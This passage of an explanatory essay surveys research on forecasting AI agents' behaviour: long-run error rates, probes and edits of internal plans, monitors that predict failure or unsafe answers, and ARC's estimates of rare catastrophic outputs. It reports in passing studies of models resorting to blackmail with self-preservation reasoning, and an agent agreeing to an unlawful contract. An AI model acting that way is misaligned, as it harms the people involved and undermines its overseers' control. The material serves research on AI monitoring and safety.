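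An error rate can also rise because later steps are harder, and a single average would hide that rise. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records, one per step, without letting it reason first. The model had to number each record, add two figures, and report whether it had seen the record's code before. It made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. But the hazard rate for errors in judging whether a code was repeated rose from 0.0019 before step 200 to 0.011 afterwards. The model became no worse at spotting a code from 5 or 40 steps earlier. The extra errors came from codes that had appeared 150 or 300 steps back, which could only happen late in the run, and from new codes that the model wrongly reported as old.

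### Correcting the record

Serval's ledger also shows that a reminder can be enough to change the chance of return. At around step 100, he altered one of the model's past answers so that its record number was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the wrong number and was still wrong about 20 steps later. When a correct reminder came before each later message, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps. In the two-state chain, the reminders raised the chance of return from about zero to more than a half without any change to the network.

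In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, hiding all but the most recent turns of an agent's history helped. But when an agent works in the world, erasing a mistake from its history leaves the consequences in place. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested whether erasing mistakes helps in that case, using two recent models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took 319 situations in which an agent had entered a wrong value while filling in a plan, restored each one exactly, and had the new model take over. They then measured how many of the next few entries it got right. In most cases, those entries included the one that had been wrong.

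The models got 66% right when given a note that pointed out the error and gave the correct value, compared with 51% when given an equally long note with no information. Rewriting the history so that the agent appeared to have already entered the correct value lowered the score to 44%, from 50% with the history unchanged. The wrong value was still in the plan, and the edited history gave the models no reason to fix it.

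The models had to continue another model's work, and most runs used up the 24 steps allowed, so these percentages aren't estimates of how often GPT-5.5 recovers in ordinary use. But the comparisons are good evidence that the chance of recovery depends on the harness as well as the model. If an engineer measures the shop agent's recovery rate and then changes how the harness summarises the agent's history, the measurement may no longer apply.

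### Do long runs fail in the same way?

When an agent fails, it may fail in the same way every time or differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by having a model attempt the same question at least 30 times. They divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much individual results scatter around that average. The researchers call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 if every failure is the same and approaches 1 as failures become purely erratic.

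Programming tasks were scored by which tests the agent's code passed. If the code passes a particular test with probability q, the error is 1 − q, the bias² is (1 − q)², and the variance is q(1 − q), so the incoherence for that test (variance divided by error) is q. When the code fails a test in every run, the error is all bias, but when it fails in 1 run in 100, the error is 99% variance.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. In all of these settings, incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared the shorter and longer halves of the attempts at each question. The longer attempts had similar average accuracy but substantially higher incoherence. A model may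 reason for longer when it is already unsure, so this doesn't show that length causes erratic failures. Instructing models to reason for longer slightly reduced incoherence in most of them.

Larger models weren't reliably more consistent. Among the Qwen3 models, incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. All of these models date from 2025, and today's are much more capable, so the numbers may have changed even if the pattern still holds.

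Erratic failures make a single run harder to forecast, but they are easier to fix by repetition. When Hägele and colleagues averaged E answers to the same question, the variance fell in proportion to 1/E and the bias stayed the same. The shop agent can average several candidate prices before it announces one, but it can't do the same with supplier orders, because each order takes effect when it is sent.

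The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This extrapolates a long way from questions with known right answers, and they accept that bias could dominate if developers train a model towards a badly chosen goal. They also measured variation between separate attempts, not gradual change in an agent's goals within one run, which a later section covers. METR's GPT-5 results include a large group of tasks that the agent failed every time, so long tasks can produce consistent failures too.

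### Before extrapolating

Suppose the shop's owner has watched the agent for a few days and found one mistake in every thousand steps. If mistakes are permanent and independent, half of all runs will have failed by step 693, and practically none will survive a month of 10,000 steps. If the agent instead corrects its mistakes after 20 steps on average, it will be on task 98% of the time throughout the month. To choose between these forecasts, the owner needs to observe what the agent does after its first mistake, and should count irreversible mistakes separately.

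The owner should also compare the error rate early and late in long runs, separately for each kind of job, and compare the steps just after a mistake with the rest. If the rate rises in either case, p^n calculated from the early success rate will overestimate the chance that a long run succeeds. Repeating each job from the same starting point would show whether failures are spread evenly or concentrated in a few jobs that the agent always gets wrong. If the agent reliably fails at one customer's request, the average rate is little help in predicting what will happen when that customer comes back.

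## What do a model's internal states reveal about its later actions?

If an agent is planning, its internal state at one step can contain information about many later steps. Suppose the shop agent orders 200 cans of cola on Monday because it intends to run a promotion on Friday. Its state on Monday must differ somehow from that of an agent without that intention, and a forecaster who could detect the difference would learn something about Friday. A success rate can't provide this information because it measures only how often steps go right.

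Agents often write down their plans, where anyone can read them. An unwritten plan survives from one step to the next only if the model works it out again from its context and notes. But within a step, the model may have settled on something it hasn't written yet. Its written plans can also differ from what it later does. The agent in Project Vend, for example, announced the end of discount codes but later offered them again. So researchers also look for plans in the model's activations.

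### Finding a plan and testing whether the network uses it

To train a probe for future actions, researchers run the network many times and save its activations at each step. When a run is over, they label the saved activations with what the agent went on to do. They then fit a small model that predicts the labels from the activations, and test it on runs that played no part in the fitting. Most probes are linear. Given activations g, a linear probe calculates a score for each possible label k by multiplying every activation by a weight and adding up the results:

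score(k) = w(k) · g

It predicts the label with the highest score.

A large probe might compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network's internal state. Given an entire chess position, for example, it could learn to play chess. Researchers guard against this by keeping probes small and comparing them with similar probes trained on the network's raw input.

Even when the information is present, the network may not use it. The shop agent's activations might record the day of the week because customers mention it, and a probe could use this to predict Friday's promotion even if the day has no influence on the agent's decision. Its forecasts would be accurate until customers stopped mentioning the day. To find out what the network uses, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the agent's actions change too. With a linear probe, they can add w(k) to g, which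 raises the score for k, and see whether the agent then does k.

### Sokoban

The best evidence that internal states can predict actions many steps ahead comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets on a small grid. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into the wrong corner makes the level unsolvable. In 2019 Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a network that learns to play from rewards alone, without a built-in model of the game or a search procedure. DRC is recurrent, meaning it carries some activations over from one move to the next. The version in the studies below updates them three times before each move.

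Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained two kinds of probe on such a network. For each square of the grid, one predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. The other predicted whether the agent would step onto the square, and from which side. Each probe had only 160 weights and read only the activations for its own square, yet both kinds did far better than probes that read the board instead. When drawn as arrows, the predictions tended to form connected routes from boxes to targets.

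The network builds these routes over several internal updates, extending them forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. In one level, the initial route took a box down a corridor where it would have blocked the agent's way to another box. A few updates later, the network had replaced it with a longer route that worked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five moves, which gave it 15 extra updates, the probes became steadily better at predicting what it would do later.

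Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, measured how far ahead such forecasts reach. Their probe predicted box movements 50 moves in advance with over 90% accuracy. This is about 40% of the 120 moves that the agent has to solve a level, and more than the entire solution of a typical training level, which takes 30 moves. (The levels in this test were harder than that.)

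A forecaster who reads the agent's plan too early will make less accurate predictions. The researchers excluded the first five moves of each game from their data because the plan was still forming. At this stage the agent often walks in a circle without touching a box, and its plan improves faster while it circles than at comparable moments in other games. Letting the network compute for six moves' worth of time before it first moved eliminated about three-quarters of these early circles. Early circling can therefore be a sign that the plan isn't ready to read.

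### Editing the route

To test whether the network uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Without any edits, the agent took the short route. The researchers then added the probe's "never" direction to the activations for squares along the short route and, at the start of the long route, added a direction that pointed into it. When they edited the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of attempts and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. With edits of similar size based on untrained probes, it did so in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts, respectively.

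These levels were simple and the researchers had designed them for the purpose. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on difficult standard levels, where they tried to change the agent's next action by editing the activations that each of their probes read:

| What the probe predicts | Accuracy of prediction (F1 score) | Edits that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will leave each square | 86.4% | 49.3% |
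| Direction in which the agent will leave each square | 72.3% | 7.1% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2% | 5.5% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3% | 4.6% |

An F1 score combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. The second and third probes predict fairly well, but editing the internal states they read hardly ever redirects the agent. A reader who saw only the middle column might conclude that all four probes had found part of the plan.

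The 49.3% for boxes probably understates how much the network relies on that information, because some edits were meant to produce a move that would obviously ruin the level. The figure rose to 82.5% when the researchers counted an edit as successful if it could produce any one of the three alternative directions without ruining the level. When they forced a bad plan on the network and then stopped editing, it usually formed a better plan and followed that instead. A forecast that the agent will solve the level can therefore be more robust than a forecast of its route, as with the simulated fly that found odours after being turned.

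An edit can also fail even though the network uses the information. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that the earlier probes had mixed activations that hold the plan with others that merely correlate with it. They inspected all 96 of the network's channels, each a grid of activations with one value per square, and identified 59 that hold parts of the plan. In one of these channels, for example, a high value means that a box on that square will go right. Editing the channels for the agent's own movements changed its action in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for edits using the earlier probe.

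Erasing what the 59 channels had carried over from the previous move reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Some channels predict movements up to about ten moves ahead, while others hold plans for moves after that. This lets the network plan to push one box right from a square and later push another box down from the same square.

The 2025 study also explains how the weights build a plan. Some weights start a route next to each box and target, and others extend it one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along the route and erase it so another can replace it. If two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. Short routes usually win because they connect to the target sooner. The network doesn't appear to compare the routes' lengths.

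This explanation let the researchers predict and control behaviour in unusual situations. They could make the agent take the longer of two routes because it chooses whichever route connects first. They also got a network trained on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 level by multiplying the weights that extend routes by 1.4, which kept long routes from fading. A probe fitted to ordinary games would have given them no reason to try either intervention. The explanation is partial, since 21 of the channels have no clear interpretation.

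Forecasting from a plan is also unusually easy in Sokoban. Nothing on the board moves unless the agent moves it, so the agent's inputs, e(t) in the earlier notation, contain no surprises. Bush and colleagues introduced surprises by adding a wall mid-game. In their examples, the network found another route, so a forecast from the original plan would have been wrong even if the probe had read that plan perfectly. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the network only sometimes switched to it. The shop agent's customers would constantly cause unexpected changes like these.

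*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, as it chose moves without the program's usual search. In selected positions, a probe of the network's activations predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Intervening on activations tied to future moves had an unusually large effect on the network's choice. Two turns are only a small part of a game, however, and the opponent may not reply as the network expects.

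### Planning inside language models

Language models produce one token at a time, but they sometimes settle on a later word before writing the words that lead up to it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations contained representations of "rabbit" and "habit". The model normally ended the line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed that representation, it wrote a different line that ended with "habit".

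This intervention is good evidence that the model used the planned word, but the plan extended only to the end of one line. Taufeeque and colleagues add that such explanations hold only for the prompt the researchers studied, whereas their own analysis of the Sokoban network's weights applies to any level.

How far ahead a model plans also seems to depend on the task. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small language models on artificial tasks and compared activations from before the model began its answer with the final-layer activations behind each token of the answer. They avoided probes because a probe's success depends partly on what the probe itself can learn. Instead, they compressed both sets of activations into short codes, A and B, and measured their mutual information:

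I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

The sum is over all pairs of codes. Mutual information is zero if knowing one code doesn't help predict the other, and it rises as the codes better predict each other.

In one task, models completed sentences of 16 to 67 tokens from an artificial grammar. The mutual information between their activations and later tokens fell to about a fifth of its initial value by ten tokens ahead. In another task, models had to find a route of four or six points through a network of connected points, and the information didn't fall steadily with distance. For four-point routes, the early activations contained more information about the second intermediate point than the first, perhaps because the model worked backwards from the goal.

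Each of these route problems had two correct routes and a decoy. Even when a model gave one correct route, its early activations shared more information with the other correct route than with the decoy. With standard training, they shared 7.6 times as much on the short problems and 1.45 times as much on the long ones. A forecaster who found a route in a model's activations could therefore be looking at one the model won't take.

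The baseline in this study is the largest value the same experiment produced, so "a fifth" means a fifth of that maximum and doesn't measure how often a forecast would be right. The method avoids fitting a probe to the answer, but its results still depend on what information a trained network keeps when it produces the codes.

### A language-model agent on a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested an agent more like those in use today. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with more than 15,000 times as many parameters as the Sokoban network. It received a text map and had to reach a goal by choosing one move at a time, reasoning in writing before each move. The researchers trained probes to predict its next ten moves all at once from its activations either just before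 or just after it reasoned about the first move.

The best probe predicted the first move correctly 66.49% of the time from activations after the model's reasoning, compared with 41.5% from activations before it. For sequences of five or more moves, the probe was more accurate with the activations from before reasoning, getting all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, the first six in 5.0%, and the first seven in 3.8%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations towards the immediate choice and away from the broader layout and the longer route. In support of this, another of their probes recovered the contents of the map's squares with about 75% accuracy before reasoning but only 60% afterwards.

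The study compares these forecasts with random guessing among four directions, which gets N moves in a row right with probability 0.25^N, or 25% for one move and about 0.1% for five. This is a weak baseline because an agent crossing a grid often continues in the same direction. If an agent repeated its last direction 70% of the time (an invented figure), a forecaster who picked one direction at random and predicted it for all five moves would be right about 6% of the time (0.25 × 0.7^4). A result of 7.3% could therefore be much less impressive than the comparison with 0.1% suggests.

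A stronger baseline would use the map and the agent's goal to predict its moves, and could do quite well without the activations. In the densest mazes, which had only one direct route to the goal, 66.6% of the agent's moves followed that route. On easier grids, nearly all its moves were on a shortest route, although there was often more than one. After the model has reasoned, its next move is almost certain, so running the model a little further would reveal the move more reliably than the probe does.

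The activations were more useful for explaining mistakes. The researchers used their map probe to reconstruct the grid as the model represented it, and the reconstruction often put the agent or the goal slightly out of place. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one, so knowing the goal alone isn't enough to predict these moves.

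Interventions were less successful than in Sokoban. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different position. This changed the model's moves only when they edited all the layers at once, either at the tokens that described the grid or just before the move. Editing a single layer at the places where the probes read the map had no effect. The forecasts also covered only five moves, a quarter of a 20-move route.

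### When the plan is in the reasoning

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it acts, and each token becomes input for the next. A decision can therefore form gradually as the model writes, without being present in any single pass through the network. To study such decisions, some researchers analyze the model's sentences instead of its activations.

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a sentence in a model's reasoning affects its final answer. The researchers cut the reasoning off just before the sentence, had the model continue many times, and compared the answers with those it gave when the sentence stayed in. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step tended to affect the answer more than sentences that carried out calculations.

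A follow-up, *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), applied resampling to scenarios in which a model sometimes resorts to blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation in the model's reasoning had little effect on whether it blackmailed anyone. A forecaster who took those sentences as the model's motive would probably have been misled.

This method can show which sentence a decision depends on, but it requires running the model many times from each point, so it doesn't replace running the model. It also forecasts only the answer that the current reasoning leads to, not later steps, when the agent has received new input and reasons again.

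### Predicting that a run will fail

A forecaster can predict whether a run will succeed without finding the agent's plan. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict failure in two text environments, a crafting game with up to 20 rounds and a simulated online shop with up to 10. The agents used three small models, with about 1.7, 3 and 7 billion parameters. In general, probes that read activations after the first round did at least as well as a monitor of the agent's behaviour did at its best, which came two or three rounds later. In one of the six combinations of model and environment, the probes became informative only after the second round.

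Ruan and colleagues used the probes to stop runs that looked likely to fail. In the best case, this saved 60.2% of the tokens the agent would have generated, while about 90% of the runs that would have succeeded continued to the end. The forecast reaches up to 19 rounds ahead, or 95% of the longest possible run, though more than a third of the runs finished within two rounds.

The comparison with behaviour is less fair than it sounds, because the activations came from a model that had processed all the text. The behaviour monitor used only the probabilities of the agent's tokens, a few lengths, and a count of error messages, so it couldn't recognise a difficult request.

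A monitor that predicts failure can score well just by recognising difficult tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) examines AUROC, the usual measure of such monitors. AUROC is the chance that a monitor gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen failed run than to a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. Reported scores for recent monitors are often between 0.85 and 0.94.

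In one of their examples, an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving the easy one nine times and the hard one once. Suppose a monitor ignores what happens in each run and assigns a failure risk of 0.9 to every attempt at the hard task and 0.1 to every attempt at the easy one. Pairing each of the ten failures with each of the ten successes gives 100 pairs. The monitor ranks 81 of them correctly, because the failure is from the hard task and the success is from the easy one. It ranks one pair the wrong way round, and the other 18 are ties because both runs are attempts at the same task. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, even though the monitor can't distinguish between attempts at the same task.

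In the large datasets the researchers studied, more than 99.93% of the pairs of runs compared different tasks or different models. A monitor given only each task's difficulty for each model reached an AUROC of up to 0.945 overall, but exactly 0.5 among runs of the same task. Early in a run, monitors of the agent's behaviour and probes of its activations both scored only 0.50 to 0.55 within a task. The signal was stronger later in a run and for weaker agents.

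Ruan and colleagues' results may therefore partly reflect how hard the tasks were. They tested each probe on tasks it hadn't seen in training, so it couldn't succeed by memorising particular tasks, but it could still have learned general signs that a task is hard. Their small models may also have shown clearer early signs of failure than a stronger agent would.

Before the agent samples its first token, no probe can predict which attempts at a task will succeed. All attempts start from the same context, so their activations are identical at that point, and a probe can at best estimate how often the agent succeeds at the task. The attempts differ only later, because of the random choice of tokens and what the environment returns.

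An estimate of difficulty is still valuable, and is sometimes all a forecaster needs. When two recent models attempted 500 tasks ten times each, one had mixed results on 40.6% of the tasks and the other on 34.8%. On the rest, all ten attempts ended the same way, so knowing the task was enough to predict the outcome. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that, with a fixed token budget, using difficulty to allocate tokens worked better than stopping runs that looked bad. Stopping runs became worthwhile only when the AUROC within a task reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

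Information about individual runs can come from sources other than activations. *Divergent Paths* (2026) uses numerical summaries of the agent's actions and the environment's responses to separate successful from failed attempts at the same task, and does so for three models. The method needs some example runs for comparison, so it suits a job that an agent repeats often, such as answering the shop's customers.

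A model's own uncertainty is a less useful early signal. *Last Step Matters* (2026) finds that uncertainty measured midway through a long research task is of limited use for predicting failure. An agent with low confidence may switch to a new line of search and succeed, and a confident agent may still fail.

### Predicting misconduct

Predicting whether an agent will do harm is different from predicting whether it will fail at its task, because an agent can be both competent and harmful. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tested ways to predict from a model's reasoning whether its final answer would be unsafe. A linear probe on the activations did this significantly better than people, strong language models or text classifiers that read the written reasoning, which was often misleading. The probe also worked well with activations from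 only an early part of the reasoning.

This is better evidence for reading activations than Ruan and colleagues' comparison, because the competing methods had access to the text. As with difficulty, however, a probe could score well by detecting which requests are much more likely than others to produce an unsafe answer. Comparing safe and unsafe answers to the same request would show how much the probe detects beyond that.

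The forecast also extends only to the end of one response. A monitor like this might stop the shop agent from sending a harmful email it was about to write. It couldn't have shown on the first day that the agent would later be willing to sign an unlawful contract for onions, because nobody had yet proposed one. At best, a probe could have detected a general willingness to agree to such proposals, and the forecaster would still have had to guess that somebody would make one.

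## Can analysing a network predict its behaviour better than running it many times?

Suppose that at each step the shop agent has a one-in-ten-million chance of wiring its whole balance to a fraudster. An engineer who tests it for a million steps has only about a 10% chance of seeing this happen even once. But if the owner runs 1,000 such shops and each takes 10,000 steps a month, they take ten million steps between them. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one theft that month is

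1 − (1 − 10^−7)^10,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%

More testing could solve this, but it would take a very large number of steps. Sampling means running a system on randomly drawn inputs and averaging the results, so it can't measure a failure that never turns up. To estimate a one-in-ten-million chance to within about 10%, the engineer would need to see around 100 thefts, which would take about a billion steps. Even showing with 95% confidence that the chance is no higher than one in ten million would take about 30 million steps without a theft.

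The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, wants to calculate such chances from the network's weights instead. It hopes developers could then train a model to lower the calculated chance of a catastrophe. Ordinary training can't penalise a catastrophe that never occurs during training.

### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the idea with a "catastrophe detector", a program that reads a model's output and returns 1 if it is catastrophic. Suppose someone analyses the detector and the model and finds that the detector returns 1 only when three independent conditions all hold, each of which holds for one input in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10^−6 × 10^−6 × 10^−6 = 10^−18. Estimating this by running the model and counting catastrophes would take roughly 10^18 samples, but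 ARC estimates that measuring the three conditions separately would take only about three million.

Three million samples are too few for a reliable estimate. In a million samples, each condition turns up once on average and has a 37% chance of not turning up at all. About three times in four, at least one condition would be missing and the estimate would be zero. With 300 million samples, still far fewer than 10^18, the estimate would typically be within about 20% of the truth. The assumption that the conditions are independent matters much more than the number of samples. If one kind of message from a fraudster triggers all three conditions together, the true chance could be close to one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. Nobody could check this by counting catastrophes, so the forecast depends on having understood the structure correctly.

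ARC's more general conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is roughly that an algorithm can use a network's structure to estimate anything that can be estimated by running the network on random inputs, at least as well and with the same amount of computing.

In ARC's notation, M_θ(c, x) is the output of a network with weights θ, where x is a random input and c is a "context" that fixes which average someone wants to know. The estimator, G, receives θ, c, a tolerance ε and an explanation π of the network's structure. Sampling with 1/ε² inputs gives an average squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. The principle is that for every type of network there is a G, and for every θ there is an explanation π no longer than a fixed multiple of θ, such that G takes at most a fixed multiple of the time needed for 1/ε² runs and

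E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]

E_c and E_x are averages over c and x. The left side is G's average squared error and the right side is sampling's. The context c is included because without it there would be only one average to estimate, and π could simply contain the answer.

G must also be "mechanistic", a term for which ARC has no formal definition. Roughly, it means that G's estimate is deduced from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. For example, suppose a network takes inputs of 20 bits, of which there are about a million, and a simple analysis suggests that its average output is 0. Someone then runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1 for the average, but a mechanistic estimate would be 100/2^20, or about 0.0001, because the analysis gives no reason to expect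 the other inputs to behave like those 100.

That looks unreasonable, since most people would bet on 1. But ARC believes that if the network does output 1 everywhere, there is a short explanation of why, and an estimator given that explanation could also return 1. The strict rule is meant for models that might behave well on whatever people test and badly elsewhere, so a hundred good results are poor evidence about the untested cases.

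An explanation might be, for example, that two parts of a calculation depend on the same input. Take three bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the formula (x1 AND x2) AND (x2 AND x3). Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so an estimator that treats them as independent gets 1/16. The formula is true exactly when all three bits are 1, so the right answer is 1/8. The error arises because x2 appears in both brackets, and an estimator given that fact can correct it.

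ARC doesn't expect people to understand the explanations for large networks. An explanation could be as big as the network and just as incomprehensible, because only an algorithm has to use it. By contrast, people understood the analysis of the Sokoban network in the last section well enough to think of new interventions. ARC's approach could produce a reliable estimate of the chance of theft without anyone learning why the agent would steal.

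The principle is limited to matching sampling because some networks may have little useful structure. If G only matched sampling, it would not help predict the one-in-ten-million theft, since it would need as much computing as running those billion steps. ARC hopes that a method that never does worse than sampling on any network will do far better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. The plan depends on this hope, although it isn't part of the principle.

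### From layer to layer

ARC's clearest success so far is with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are among the simplest neural networks. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's activations and replaces negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU. The researchers set the weights at random, as developers do before training, and estimated each network's average output over random inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve).

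Their method, cumulant propagation, calculates how the distribution of activations changes from one layer to the next, without running the network on any input. It summarises each distribution by its cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, which measure how much activations vary and how far they vary together. Third-order and higher cumulants are zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one.

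A made-up network with two inputs is small enough to work through. The inputs, x1 and x2, are independent and Gaussian, with average 0 and variance 1. The first layer computes

z1 = 0.6x1 + 0.8x2 and z2 = 0.8x1 − 0.6x2

The variables z1 and z2 each have variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Their covariance is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so they are independent. ReLU turns each into an activation with average 1/√(2π), or 0.399, and variance 0.341. The second layer subtracts one activation from the other to give u, which has average 0 and variance 0.682, and the network's output is ReLU(u).

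If u were Gaussian, the average output would be √0.682 × 0.399 = 0.329. The true average is 0.282. The estimate is too high because u isn't Gaussian, and is exactly zero for a quarter of all inputs. Correcting for u's fourth-order cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.313. This isn't impressive, since about 120 random inputs would typically match the first estimate's accuracy. But in a wide network each weighted sum has hundreds of terms, and sums of many roughly independent terms are close to Gaussian. The corrections are then small, and a few of them can give a very accurate answer.

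Wu and colleagues tracked cumulants up to the fourth order in networks with up to 256 neurons per layer. They computed the true averages from about 17 billion random inputs. At a width of 256, the best versions of their method outperformed sampling, given equal computing, by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the fourth-order version did worse than sampling. They also proved that, for networks with fixed depth and polynomial activation functions, reaching a small enough error ε takes about n²/ε² computing with sampling and about n/ε² with their method, where n is the width.

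The method was especially good at estimating rare events. In one test, the researchers made the last layer return 1 if a value was above 3 and 0 otherwise, then estimated how often it returned 1. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples, the method had a typical error under 30% when the true chance was about two in a million. A tester who ran that many samples would almost never see the event and would do better to guess zero. The method outperformed all the alternatives until the chance was nearly 10,000 times smaller than one in 5,695.

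These comparisons count arithmetic operations, not running time. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has optimised the program. ARC expects this can be fixed, but the loss of accuracy in deeper networks is a harder problem. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC invited the public to improve on its methods, with at least $100,000 in prizes. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the first phase used 32-layer networks.

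In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, contestant skye_nygaard (2026) reports a score on those networks 4.2 times better than the contest's sampling benchmark, without analysing the networks. The method runs every network on the same carefully spaced inputs instead of random ones. Beating random sampling therefore doesn't show that an algorithm has used a network's structure.

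Trained networks are much harder to handle than deep ones. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and a method that keeps only the low-order ones would miss them. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be an algorithm that updates the explanation each time training changes the weights, so that the explanation always records which high-order cumulants matter. ARC has ideas for this algorithm but hasn't built it.

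### Rare outputs of small language models

Estimating rare behaviour in trained language models is possible on a small scale. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies one-, two- and four-layer transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. (This is Gabriel Wu, not the Wilson Wu who led the work on random networks.) Wu and Hilton fed the models eight kinds of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or English words in random order, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice to come next. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured these with about 4.3 billion runs, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

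Their most successful approach was importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare output and then corrects the estimate for the search. If an input normally occurs with probability p(x) and the search draws it with probability q(x), each input that produces the output counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. For example, suppose the shop agent can make a certain mistake only when a message contains a word that appears in one message in a million. If a tester puts the word in half of the test messages, each mistake counts as 10^−6/0.5, or two millionths. If the agent makes the mistake in a tenth of the messages with the word, the estimated chance of the mistake is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.000002, or one in ten million. A few hundred test messages would be enough for a rough estimate.

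But the tester has to find the word first. Wu and Hilton also tried methods that don't need an example of the rare output. The better of these, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the activations behind each output into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It then pairs every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 observations into more than four billion artificial ones. It beat ordinary sampling but not importance sampling.

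Wu and Hilton give an example in which searching would fail. Suppose a model computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. It is infeasible to find an input that produces a chosen output, but someone who knows what the function does can treat the bits as random and estimate the chance of that output as one in 2^256.

The success of importance sampling is also less clear because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's raw estimates, using a formula fitted to the true chances, before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would know the true chances in practice. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often found no input that produced the rarest outputs, so it estimated their chances as zero. Quadratic logit decomposition didn't return zeros but tended to estimate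 too high, because uncorrelated activations aren't necessarily independent.

Parulekar and Liu's own method reaches a rare event in stages. A one-in-a-billion event could be split into nine stages, each with a one-in-ten chance. The method starts with many artificial activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it did better than quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, as they might reasonably do for a shop owner worried about theft, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it tended to overestimate.

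All of these estimates are for a single token that a small model produces after reading random text. Wu and Hilton say the behaviours people worry about are more likely to involve long chains of output or interaction with the world. Parulekar and Liu describe newer work by Angell and colleagues that estimates the chance of a harmful reply to a fixed question. A reply like this is closer to what an agent does in one step.

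### Whole runs as one computation

Applying a network repeatedly is itself one longer computation, so in principle the same approach covers whole runs. An appendix to *Competing with sampling* applies the matching sampling principle to a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. Here θ is the text of a program instead of a set of weights, and the machine stops every program after a million steps. The principle then implies that a single estimator, given a suitable explanation of each program, could match sampling at estimating that program's average output.

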